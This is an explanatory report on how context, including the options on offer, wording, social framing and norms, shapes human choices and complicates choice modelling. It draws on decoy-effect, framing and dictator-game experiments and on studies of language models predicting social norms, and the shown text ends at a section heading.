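# Why context makes human decisions hard for AI to model

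## What does it mean for a choice to depend on its context?

A person's choice depends on the option itself, the person's lasting traits, and the context. Context is everything else that affects the choice, including the other options, the wording, the place, the time and the people present. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists who build models to predict human choices must decide whether and how to include context.

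How appropriate people consider reading depends on where it happens. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a survey in which 555 people in the United States rated everyday behaviours from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading in class averaged 7.89, reading in church 6.43 and reading on a downtown sidewalk 4.45. A forecaster who knew the behaviour but not the place might guess the average of the three, about 6.3, and would be off by more than 1.5 points for both the classroom and the sidewalk.

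These three may not be quite the same act. Strimling and colleagues suspect that respondents took reading in church to mean reading hymns or scripture, so a place may change what people think the option is as well as how they judge it. A rating also differs from a choice, since someone can think reading on a sidewalk is odd and do it anyway, but ratings do measure the expectations under which people choose.

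The modelling task is to estimate

P(choice | options, person, context)

where the bar means "given". A choice model is any formula or trained network that supplies this probability for each option. Researchers can list the options, and they can describe the person by age, income or past behaviour. Nobody has an agreed list of what belongs under context. Andrew Stier, who co-led a working group on the subject in October 2025, went into it asking whether a general model of context is possible at all, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Why context matters in decision-making* (2025).

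### Three layers of context

Context comes in layers that change at different speeds, and some of them are much easier to get into a dataset than others.

The layer of context closest to the choice is the choice set, which consists of the options available when someone chooses and the wording that describes them. It can change within a minute, such as when a shop runs out of a brand or a survey writer rephrases a question. A context effect is a change in what people choose when the context changes but the options they are comparing stay the same. Most of the classic demonstrations of context effects come from the choice set layer because experimenters can control it easily.

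Beyond the choice set, a choice depends on the social situation, meaning where the person is, who else is there, and which social conventions apply. A social convention, or social norm, is an unwritten, shared expectation about what people do in a given situation. Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates to judge 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. The behaviour, the situation and the particular pairing of the two each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the answers. The effect of the pairing makes such judgements harder to model, because a model can't judge shouting in church just by adding one number for shouting to another for church. It also has to learn something about that particular combination.

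Half a century later, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger version, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Norms varied far more across situations than across societies. Whether an everyday act like laughing out loud is acceptable therefore usually depends more on whether the person is in a library or at a party than on which country they are in.

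The outermost layer is the period in which the choice takes place, including its economy, laws, technology and manners. Manners mostly change slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with ratings from 2000 to 2003 and found small changes, in the same direction almost everywhere. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 countries compared, and flirting less acceptable in most of them. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (2023) reports that Americans now judge behaviours that can bother bystanders, such as loud or aggressive ones, more harshly than students did fifty years earlier. Other conditions can change quickly. The Santa Fe Institute lists recessions, pandemics and political turmoil among the things that can push people into survival mode, in which they give more weight to the present and less to the future.

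All the answers in a survey from a single month come from the same period, so a model fitted to that survey cannot learn how the period influences them.

### The simplest choice model

The simplest choice model ignores nearly all of this. It gives each option i a fixed value v_i, a number for how attractive the option is, and turns the values into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(v_i) / sum of exp(v_j)

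The sum runs over every option j in the choice set, and exp(v) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power v. Suppose tea has a value of 2 and coffee a value of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, which add up to 10.11. The probability of choosing tea is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73, and the probability of choosing coffee is 0.27, so the higher-valued option is more likely, but not certain, to be chosen.

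The psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at this rule in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. In his version, as Decision Science News recounts, each option has a positive strength (here, exp(v)), and the chance of choosing it equals its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. Economists know the rule as the multinomial logit model, while neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists fit it to data under the name softmax (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

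If we add juice to the menu with a value of 1, the sum rises to 12.83, so tea falls to 0.58, coffee falls to 0.21, and juice takes 0.21. Tea and coffee each lose about a fifth of their share, but the odds between them stay at roughly 2.7 to 1, as they would whatever the third drink was. As TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* shows, dividing P(i) by P(j) cancels the sum and leaves exp(v_i) / exp(v_j), which includes no other option. The assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

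Luce started from the assumption and derived the formula. Under his choice axiom, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm state it, the probability of picking tea from the full menu equals the probability of picking tea from a shorter menu, times the probability that a choice from the full menu is one of the drinks on the shorter menu. In the drinks example, 0.73 × (0.58 + 0.21) comes to 0.58, which matches the probability of picking tea from the full menu.

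According to the documentation for the statistics program Stata, the independence assumption holds only if the errors, the parts of an option's appeal that the model leaves out, are unrelated from one option to the next. The standard counterexample is a traveller choosing between a car, a blue bus and an otherwise identical red bus. An unrecorded dislike of buses would affect both buses' errors, making them related. People violate independence in other ways too.

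The formula contains two restrictions that are easy to confuse. It fixes each option's value, so place and time have no influence, and it assumes independence, so the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. A modeller can relax the first restriction and keep the second, for instance by giving tea a value of 2 at breakfast and 0 at midnight. The odds between tea and coffee then change with the hour, but at any given hour the juice still doesn't affect them.

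### Fitting a model to past choices

Researchers can't observe v directly, so they infer it from records of what people chose. If 100 people could have tea or coffee and 73 took tea, the odds were 73 to 27. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.99, so the record fits a value for tea about 1 higher than the value for coffee. Only the difference affects the probabilities, so values of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1.

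With more options and more people, a computer does the arithmetic, but the principle is the same. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the model as a function that takes a choice problem and predicts what people will do. The computer adjusts the function's parameters, which are numbers, until the predictions are as close as possible to the choices in a training set. The function may be a weighted sum of the options' features or a deep neural network, which passes the features through many layers of simple units and can represent far more complicated relationships between features and choices.

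A flexible enough function can match its training set perfectly by memorising it. Researchers therefore keep some choice problems out of the training set and measure the model's error on those. Low error on these held-out problems is good evidence that the model has picked up a pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern holds in other contexts, because the held-out problems usually come from the same collection as the training set. If every record comes from one canteen in one winter, a good score shows only that the model can predict choices in that canteen in that winter.

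Most models also learn from static training data, meaning examples collected up to a certain date and then left unchanged. This is true of a formula with two parameters and of a large language model, a network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then adjust to follow instructions. Strimling and colleagues describe large language models as relying entirely on statistical learning from text, without lived experience of the situations in it.

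Unlike the drinks formula, a language model can receive a description of the current situation from its user, even though its parameters don't change after training. Strimling and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, a behaviour and a situation and asked it to estimate the average rating that Americans would give. So a model trained on static data can still receive fresh context, though it may not use that context well.

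### When new cases differ from the training data

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases people apply it to. For example, a caterer might use a model of students' lunch orders to plan hospital dinners. To classify these shifts, we can let X be the recorded case (the options, the person and whatever context the record includes) and Y the response.

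In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but people respond to each case as before, so P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. A canteen might attract more pensioners, who order what pensioners there have always ordered. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a cough detector trained on hospital recordings and then used on coughs that people record on their phones.

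In a conditional shift, the response to the same recorded case changes, so P(Y | X) changes. The change in attitudes to crying looks like a conditional shift. Eriksson and colleagues found that the average rating of crying in the same ten situations rose by 0.56 on a six-step scale between the two surveys.

Papers use these terms differently. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses "concept shift" or "Y|X shift" for what this report calls conditional shift. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark for neural networks on scientific data, reserves "conditional shift" for a change in P(X | Y) rather than P(Y | X).

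A model that had learned the right response to every case would still be right after a covariate shift, but a conditional shift would make it wrong. Real models tend to perform poorly on cases that were rare in training, and a covariate shift can make those cases more common. It can also introduce cases that never occurred in training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* shows that the usual measures of conditional shift then fail, because the old data do not determine a response to compare with the new one.

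The kind of shift a researcher sees also depends on what the record includes. Suppose the later survey had reached more people from a group that is relaxed about crying, and nobody had recorded who belonged to that group. The data would show a conditional shift even if nobody's attitude had changed. *When Shift Happens* (2025) argues that shifts usually come from a change in an unobserved variable. If that variable affected the choice, it is hidden context, meaning context that mattered but was not recorded.

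### Three claims that people run together

The claim that context makes human choices hard to model can mean at least three things: that people's choices depend on context, that the data lack the context, or that the model fails to use the context it has. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different fix.

To test whether people's choices depend on context, a researcher changes the context, keeps the options the same and checks whether people choose differently. The test doesn't involve a model, and strong dependence on context doesn't by itself make people hard to predict. If someone always reads in class and never on the sidewalk, an observer who knows where that person is can predict perfectly whether they will read.

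Whether the data lack the context depends on what was recorded. If the American survey had recorded the behaviour and the rating but not the place, every model fitted to it would have to give reading the same score in class and on the sidewalk. A bigger network would not help, because someone would have to go back and record the place.

A researcher can test whether a model uses its context only by supplying the context and checking the predictions. Such tests have had mixed results. When GPT-4.5 was told the place, it came closer to the average American rating than any of the 555 participants' own ratings did. But in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), four newer or equally capable language models were given the name of a society along with the behaviour and the situation, and their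 estimates varied across 90 societies by less than half as much as the survey averages did.

The paper does not conclude that the models ignored the society named in the prompt. The training text may have held too little about many of these societies, in which case the data lacked the context, or the models may have held knowledge that the prompt did not bring out. Asking in the local survey language, which was tried for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, depending on the model, which hints at unused knowledge. In a smaller check on four societies, though, the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

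## How do the options on offer and the wording of a question change what people choose?

The easiest way for an experimenter to change the context of a choice is to add another option. If independence of irrelevant alternatives held, every new option would take from the others in proportion to their shares, as juice did from tea and coffee. People often depart from that pattern, and not always in the same direction.

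### Adding a similar option

Suppose half of travellers go by car and half by blue bus, and then a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour. If travellers value the two buses equally and the odds between car and blue bus stay even, each option gets a third, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. It is more plausible that the car keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each. This is an example of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

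The psychologist Amos Tversky explained the effect in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects. People pick one feature, drop every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left, rather than adding up each option's good points. More important features are more likely to be picked. A traveller who starts with "leaves whenever I like" drops both buses, while one who starts with "no need to park" drops the car and then picks a bus more or less at random. If each feature comes up half the time, the car gets 50% and each bus 25%. In Tversky's experiment, eight people chose repeatedly among gambles and among college applicants, and an added option took more choices from the option most like it than independence allows.

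Elimination by aspects gives up independence but keeps a weaker assumption, regularity, under which adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. If menu T contains everything on menu S and more, then for any option x on S,

P(x chosen from S) ≥ P(x chosen from T)

The similarity effect is consistent with regularity, since the blue bus loses passengers and the car gains none. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, quote Luce as writing in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not contradicted, but their own experiment did contradict it.

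### Adding a worse option

An invented example shows how adding an option can change what people choose. Flat A is ten minutes from the office and costs $1,000 a month. Flat B is thirty minutes away and costs $800. Half of tenants choose each. The agent then lists flat D, which is fifteen minutes away and costs $1,050. D is farther away and more expensive than A, but closer than B. Now 60% of tenants choose A, 38% choose B and 2% choose D.

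| | A | B | D | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 |
| D added (invented result) | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.58 |
| D added, if values stay fixed | 49% | 49% | 2% | 1.00 |

Adding D changed the odds between A and B, which violates independence. It also raised A's own share, which violates regularity and is harder to repair. In the simplest choice model, adding D adds a positive term to the denominator of A's share and leaves the numerator, exp(v_A), unchanged, so A's predicted share must fall.

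Letting values differ between tenants doesn't explain A's rise from 50% to 60%. Suppose each tenant has their own values for the flats, which may even vary from day to day, and takes the flat they rank highest. A tenant who would pick B from the first two flats ranks B above A. Listing D might lead that tenant to take D, but they would switch to A only if D's presence changed how they value A or B. So no model can produce the rise if the value it gives each flat doesn't depend on which others are listed.

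Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect, or decoy effect. D is the decoy, A is the target and B is the competitor. Huber and colleagues tested it on 153 business students, who chose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. Two numbers described each option. For example, one beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy at $1.80 with a rating of 40 was clearly worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second.

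When Huber and colleagues compared groups of students who saw different menus, adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. Students chose the decoy itself only about 2% of the time. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The effect was much smaller this time, as the target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. The researchers suspect that many students just repeated their earlier answers.

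An option that almost nobody wants can make another one more popular. Across the six products, adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 13 points, whether or not the decoy was the more extreme version. This counts against the idea that decoys work by widening the range of quality on offer. With a beer rated 40 on the menu, quality runs from 40 to 70 instead of 50 to 70, so the cheap beer's 20-point deficit may look smaller. But if that explained the effect, a decoy rated 30 should work better than one rated 40.

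Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a reason, and that the decoy supplies one. People may disagree about whether price matters more than quality, but anyone can see that the target beats the decoy. If this explanation is right, the effect should grow when people expect to defend their choices. Simonson gave 372 students a similar task, telling some that their answers were confidential and others that the class would evaluate their answers. The two main beers cost $1.90 and $2.80. Overall, the $1.90 beer's share was 31% with no decoy, 43% with a decoy worse than the $1.90 beer, and 19% with a decoy worse than the $2.80 beer.

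Expecting to be judged strengthened the effect. Among students whose answers were confidential, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favoured it and 57% chose it when the decoy favoured the other beer, a gap of 10 points. Among students who expected an evaluation, the figures were 87% and 53%, a gap of 34 points. Across the two beers and two cars tested, the gap was on average 17 points wider when students expected an evaluation.

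### Becoming the middle option

Simonson's theory also led to a new prediction, the compromise effect. If people look for a choice they can defend, an option should gain when a change in the menu puts it in the middle, even if it isn't clearly better than anything else. In one test, students chose among calculators, where those with more functions were also more likely to need repair. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% repair risk got 48% when it was the middle option and 26% when it was at one end. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the differences were statistically significant. Unlike the attraction effect, the compromise effect was not reliably stronger in this study when students expected to justify their choices, although it had been in Simonson's pilot.

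In one experiment, every student chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. Some students also saw a 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, and others saw a 16-hour battery with a 6% risk. In both cases, the questionnaire described the extra battery as unavailable. Of the students who saw the 10-hour battery, 66% chose the 12-hour one, compared with 40% of those who saw the 16-hour battery. Nobody could choose the extra battery, so its description alone changed what students chose.

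The compromise effect can violate independence without violating regularity. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Tversky and Simonson offered people cameras. People split about evenly between a cheap basic camera and a mid-range one. When an expensive, high-quality camera was added, about half still chose the mid-range camera, and about a quarter chose each of the other two. The mid-range camera's share didn't rise, but its odds against the basic camera rose from about even to about 2 to 1.

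The expensive camera resembled the mid-range camera more than the basic one, yet it took share from the basic one. The red bus took passengers from the blue bus, which it closely resembled. So a modeller who knows only that a new option resembles an old one can't tell whether the old one will lose share.

### Changing the words or the task

Changing the wording can also change what people choose, even when the options stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there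 was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

Each programme saves 200 people on average, in either wording. Tversky and Kahneman treat the two versions as the same problem in different frames, and argue that a rational person's preference shouldn't reverse between them. But the versions may not be quite the same, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. A reader who took it to mean "at least 200" would be right to prefer that programme. The wording would then have changed what the option meant to that reader, much as a church may change what people take "reading" to mean. Either way, a dataset that recorded only the numbers of lives and the probabilities would contain two identical problems, one with 72% choosing the sure programme and one with 22%, and no model using only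 those data could fit both.

People may even reverse their preferences when the options and their wording stay the same and only the task changes. For example, two hypothetical bets, a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 15% chance of winning $60, are each worth $9 on average. In experiments with pairs like this, many people choose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, explain that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences them less. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found that the pattern extended beyond students in a laboratory to gamblers in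 Las Vegas.

Preference reversals make it hard to infer people's values from their behaviour. People's choices imply that they place a higher value on the bet that is more likely to win, but the prices they give for the same bets imply that they place a lower value on it. A model fitted to those prices would therefore predict many of the same people's choices backwards.

People's preferences can also change when they see options one at a time. In 1998 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to value a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, or a larger set that contained the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the smaller one gave the higher value. People who saw both could see that the larger set contained everything in the smaller one, and they valued it more. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are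 hard to judge without a comparison. Most people who saw only the larger set would not know whether 31 intact pieces was a lot, but they would know that the broken pieces were a defect.

Andrew Vonasch and colleagues repeated three of Hsee's experiments in 2023. In all three, people who judged the options separately again favoured the lesser one. The results were less consistent when people judged the options side by side, and people didn't significantly prefer the larger dinnerware set. So the evidence that separate judgments can favour the lesser option is stronger than the evidence that comparison corrects this.

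### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Economists traditionally assumed that people already have a ranking of the options, and that their choices, prices and ratings reveal it. Different methods would then give the same ranking, apart from noise. Tversky argued in a later research report that the evidence against this requires a constructive view, in which people work out at least part of their preference as they answer. He suggested that people give an attribute more weight when it is compatible with the form of the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, which would explain why the prize counts for more when people name a price.

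Paul Slovic defended the constructive view too, as did John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who stressed that people switch between several decision strategies to suit the task. The same person may weigh everything when choosing between two options but discard most of them on price alone when there are twenty. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) add that people often look for reasons for their choices and build them on the spot, an idea Simonson had already used to explain the effects of decoys and compromises.

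If people construct their preferences when they are asked a question, some of the preferences a modeller wants to estimate don't exist before then. More data about past choices would show more precisely how people answered earlier questions, but a new question could lead them to use a different strategy.

People do have some stable preferences. Simonson's students rated how much each attribute mattered to them before choosing, and those ratings still helped predict their choices after Simonson accounted for decoys. Almost nobody in these experiments picked the decoy. Researchers also tend to test options that people find about equally attractive, because small effects are easier to detect there. A decoy probably wouldn't persuade many tenants to pay ten times the rent. The view that people construct their preferences as they choose is most plausible when they are torn or have little experience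 with the options, and in those cases context can determine the choice.

### Good reasons to care about the menu

Some choices depend on what else is available, for sensible reasons. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest is offered a basket of fruit. If it holds only one apple, the guest declines it because taking the last piece would be greedy. If it holds two, the guest takes one. If the guest is equally likely to take either apple, adding the second raises the first one's chance of being chosen from zero to one half, which violates regularity.

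Huber and colleagues mention similar cases from earlier work by Ruth Corbin and Anthony Marley. A diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu may order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. A woman in a small town who doesn't want anyone else to have the same hat may avoid a hat if the shop has two of them.

In all these cases, a modeller can keep the assumption that values are fixed by describing the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different acts, and the guest can give each a constant value. But this works only if the modeller knows that it matters whether an apple is the last one. That information comes from a rule of politeness, not from the list of fruit, and such rules also vary with the situation.

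If modellers used the same repair freely, they could explain away any reversal by declaring that the options were different. The repair is more convincing when someone can say beforehand what the chooser can learn from the menu. A guest who sees a second apple knows that taking one won't empty the basket. A shopper might conceivably infer something from a decoy beer about which beers are popular, and Huber and colleagues list a mistaken inference of this kind among their possible explanations. A buyer learns rather less from an out-of-stock battery.

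### When the attraction effect disappears

Researchers have argued about the attraction effect almost since its discovery. Some suspected early on that it came from numbers that meant little to participants, since few students know what a beer with a quality rating of 50 tastes like. In 1987 Srinivasan Ratneshwar and colleagues explained the numbers more fully and, as Simonson recounts, the effect shrank but didn't vanish. Later experiments found it with gambles that participants played for real money, where the numbers were probabilities and cash amounts.

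In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin challenged the effect more broadly. They reported that it doesn't typically appear when people experience a product, for instance by tasting a drink. It also tends to disappear when a picture replaces even one of the numbers, as when people choosing between hotel rooms see the prices as numbers but the quality in a photo. They suggested that a photo doesn't allow the kind of comparison that produces the effect when people see tables of numbers, and they doubted that the effect matters much in practice. In 2021 Andras Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett also reported an effect of about zero in naturalistic choices.

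Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that they would expect the effect only if the chooser is nearly indifferent between target and competitor, cares about both attributes to a similar degree, and easily notices that the target beats the decoy. The decoy also can't be too unattractive. A photo of a hotel room can violate several of these conditions at once. Pictures themselves may not be the problem, since a 2017 study by Evanthia Dimara and colleagues found the effect with scatter plots, where a viewer can see at a glance that one point is better than another on both axes.

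The reply is reasonable, but with so many conditions attached, the attraction effect no longer supports a general claim that adding an inferior product will raise sales of a better one. It still supports the narrower claim that fixed values can't describe all human choices, because a single reliable violation of regularity is enough to show that. The experiments with photos and tastings suggest that the conditions often don't hold in ordinary shopping.

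Adding an option can change people's choices even in hypothetical decisions with high stakes. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, asked 1,256 clinicians to imagine that they had one ventilator left during the Covid-19 pandemic. Patient A had a 25% chance of surviving with it and a life expectancy of 11 years after recovery. Patient B had a 21% chance and 15 years. When these were the only two patients, 37% of clinicians chose B. When the list also included patient D, who had a 16% chance and 13 years, both worse than B's, 45% chose B and 1% chose D. Adding D doesn't seem to be a good reason to move the ventilator from A to B.

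The same researchers gave the ventilator problem to members of the public, and B's share rose from 38% to 48%. In a parallel version about the drug remdesivir, with every number one unit higher, it rose only from 41% to 42%. The difference between these two changes could be chance, because each condition had only about 335 people and each change therefore has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The public showed no compromise effect in either version. When a patient with a lower chance of survival but 22 or 23 years of life expectancy made B the middle option, B's share did not rise relative to A's.

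The size of a context effect itself depends on context, so a modeller can't keep fixed values and add a standard correction, such as ten points for any option that dominates another. In the 1982 experiment, the average gain was 10 points for beers, 2 for lotteries and 16 for television sets. Some of that spread is noise, because most of the groups who saw a decoy had fewer than 40 students. But noise is a poor explanation for the other findings, that the effect is larger for people who expect to justify themselves and close to zero for people looking at photos of hotel rooms. A formula for context effects therefore has to include how the options are presented and who the chooser's audience is, as well as which options are on the menu.

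## How do social situations and unwritten conventions change what people do?

A change in the social meaning of a situation can also change what people choose, even when the options and payoffs stay the same. Many experiments on this use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each player gets $4 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $6 and the other player gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

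### The name of the game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known of these experiments in 2004. They had participants play a prisoner's dilemma, and told half of them that it was called the Wall Street Game and the other half that it was called the Community Game. According to *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews such experiments, 48 people played seven rounds each, and cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

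Liberman and colleagues ran the experiment with Stanford undergraduates and with Israeli pilots. They also asked people who knew the players, such as dormitory staff and flying instructors, to predict who would cooperate. The players' reputations were useless for telling cooperators from defectors. According to a reader's summary of the study, *Paper* (2012), even the people who knew the players underestimated how much the situation mattered, expecting the game's name to change cooperation by only 15 to 20 points, roughly half the actual effect.

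The original estimate is probably too high. In later prisoner's dilemmas that compared a community name with a financial one, cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the community name among 448 people and 10.7 points higher among 204. In another with 52 people, where the other name mentioned bankers, it was 8.9 points lower under the community name. Effects also tend to be weaker in public goods games, in which group members choose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports a new public goods experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name when they played ten rounds, but not when they made only one decision.

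A game's name might make people want to cooperate, or it might change what they expect others to do. In an experiment with 448 people, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that the name stopped mattering when the players moved one after the other. The second player then knows what the first has done, so the name can't change what they expect, though it could still change how much they want to cooperate. The effect also vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Both results suggest that the name affects cooperation mainly by changing what players expect of each other.

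Expectations could also explain why the effect sometimes reverses. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, found that groups contributed less in one version of the Community Game, mainly because the people who moved first gave less. In an earlier version of the study, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions were higher under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about one another. The effect of the word "community" therefore depends on what the particular players think it will lead the others to do, so a modeller can't assume that it always raises contributions by the same amount.

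### Giving when taking is possible

In a dictator game, one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) recounts that in most experiments, more than 60% of dictators give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money.

List tested whether people stay this generous when their options change. Everyone received $5, and the dictators, students at the University of Maryland, received another $5. In the basic version, they could give away any part of the extra $5. In other versions, they could also take money from the stranger.

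| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | –$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, after everyone earned their money | 47 | 6% | –$1.00 |

Only half as many students gave money to a stranger once they could also take $1 from them. A preference about final amounts doesn't explain the drop. If a student gives away $1 because they would rather leave with $9 and the stranger with $6 than keep everything, they can still do that when taking is possible.

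In the last two versions, dictators had the same options with the same payoffs. The only difference was that in one, both people had first earned their money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour. The median dictator took $4.50 when the money was a windfall and nothing when people had earned it. The two versions would look identical in a dataset that listed only the options and payoffs.

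List suggests that players in the dictator game, who decide how to split money with a stranger, use cues to work out which norms apply. If an experimenter hands a player money and asks whether they would like to share it, keeping it all looks entirely selfish, but it looks fairly decent if the player could also have taken the stranger's money.

Nicholas Bardsley had already run a similar experiment, in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. In *Dictator game giving* (2008), he reports that the option to take could reverse people's generosity, and argues that much of the giving may be an artefact of the experiment, with participants giving because they think the procedure calls for it. On this view, dictators are still responding to a social expectation, but one that exists only in the laboratory, so we would learn little about generosity elsewhere from a model fitted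 to their gifts.

### Measuring a norm separately from behaviour

If the only evidence for a change in norms is a change in giving, using the norms to explain the giving can be circular. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber avoided this by measuring the norm with one group of people and using it to predict the choices of another.

Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to read about a dictator game and rate every possible action on a four-step scale from "very socially inappropriate" (scored –1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). Raters earned an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly selected action matched the most common rating in their session, so they had a financial incentive to report what they thought others would say, even if they disagreed.

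Each rater first saw one of two games. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the "bully" game, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The two games allow the same final divisions, but the ratings differ.

| Dictator ends with, stranger ends with | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | –0.80 | –0.90 |
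| $9, $1 | –0.64 | –0.83 |
| $8, $2 | –0.44 | –0.67 |
| $7, $3 | –0.16 | –0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | –0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

People rated leaving the stranger with $4 as mildly appropriate when the dictator had given the money and mildly inappropriate when the dictator had taken $1. The ratings fell most for the divisions between the two extremes. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would split equally in the bully game, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything.

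Another 106 students then played one of the games anonymously with real money, and both predictions held. Among those who gave away no more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who kept more than half, 40% left the stranger with nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game.

To find out how much the norm mattered, Krupka and Weber replaced the fixed value in the simplest choice model with

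value of an action = β × (dollars kept) + γ × (appropriateness rating)

and estimated β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858. The gap between the worst and best possible ratings is 2, so moving from one to the other was worth 2γ/β, or $5.66, to the average dictator. With these weights, the predicted odds of splitting equally rather than keeping everything are 0.84 to 1 in the standard game and 1.13 to 1 in the bully game. The actual numbers were 8 against 16 and 18 against 16, which are odds of 0.50 and 1.13. The formula gets the direction right but understates the change, and this is a lenient test because Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to the same choices.

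They also tried a harder test, using the same weights with new ratings to predict the results of other researchers' experiments. In one, List compared dictators who could only give with dictators who could also take $1. Raters scored keeping all the money at –0.75 when the dictator could only give, but at –0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1. In another experiment, by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, dictators could leave with $10 before the stranger learned about the game. Raters scored leaving at –0.07, far better than playing and keeping everything, and average giving fell by about half when leaving was possible. The weights predicted the general pattern of both changes, but they predicted too much fairness in List's game, where the stakes were smaller and dictators would give up only about $2.67 to act appropriately.

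This is good evidence that norms can explain changes in behaviour that look arbitrary when a modeller considers only the money. But the formula needs new ratings for every new situation. The modeller must therefore find out what people consider appropriate, which is easier than predicting what they will do only if someone can ask them.

The ratings seem to measure something people share. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found that they stayed much the same whether dictators, recipients or outsiders gave them. The ratings also depend on whose norm the rater is trying to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, and found that foreign-born students in the United States gave different ratings when they had to match other students there than when they had to match people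 from their home country. A person's own beliefs about tipping are therefore not enough to predict how they will tip, because they may know two conventions and use whichever suits the people they are with.

### Why behaviour can switch abruptly

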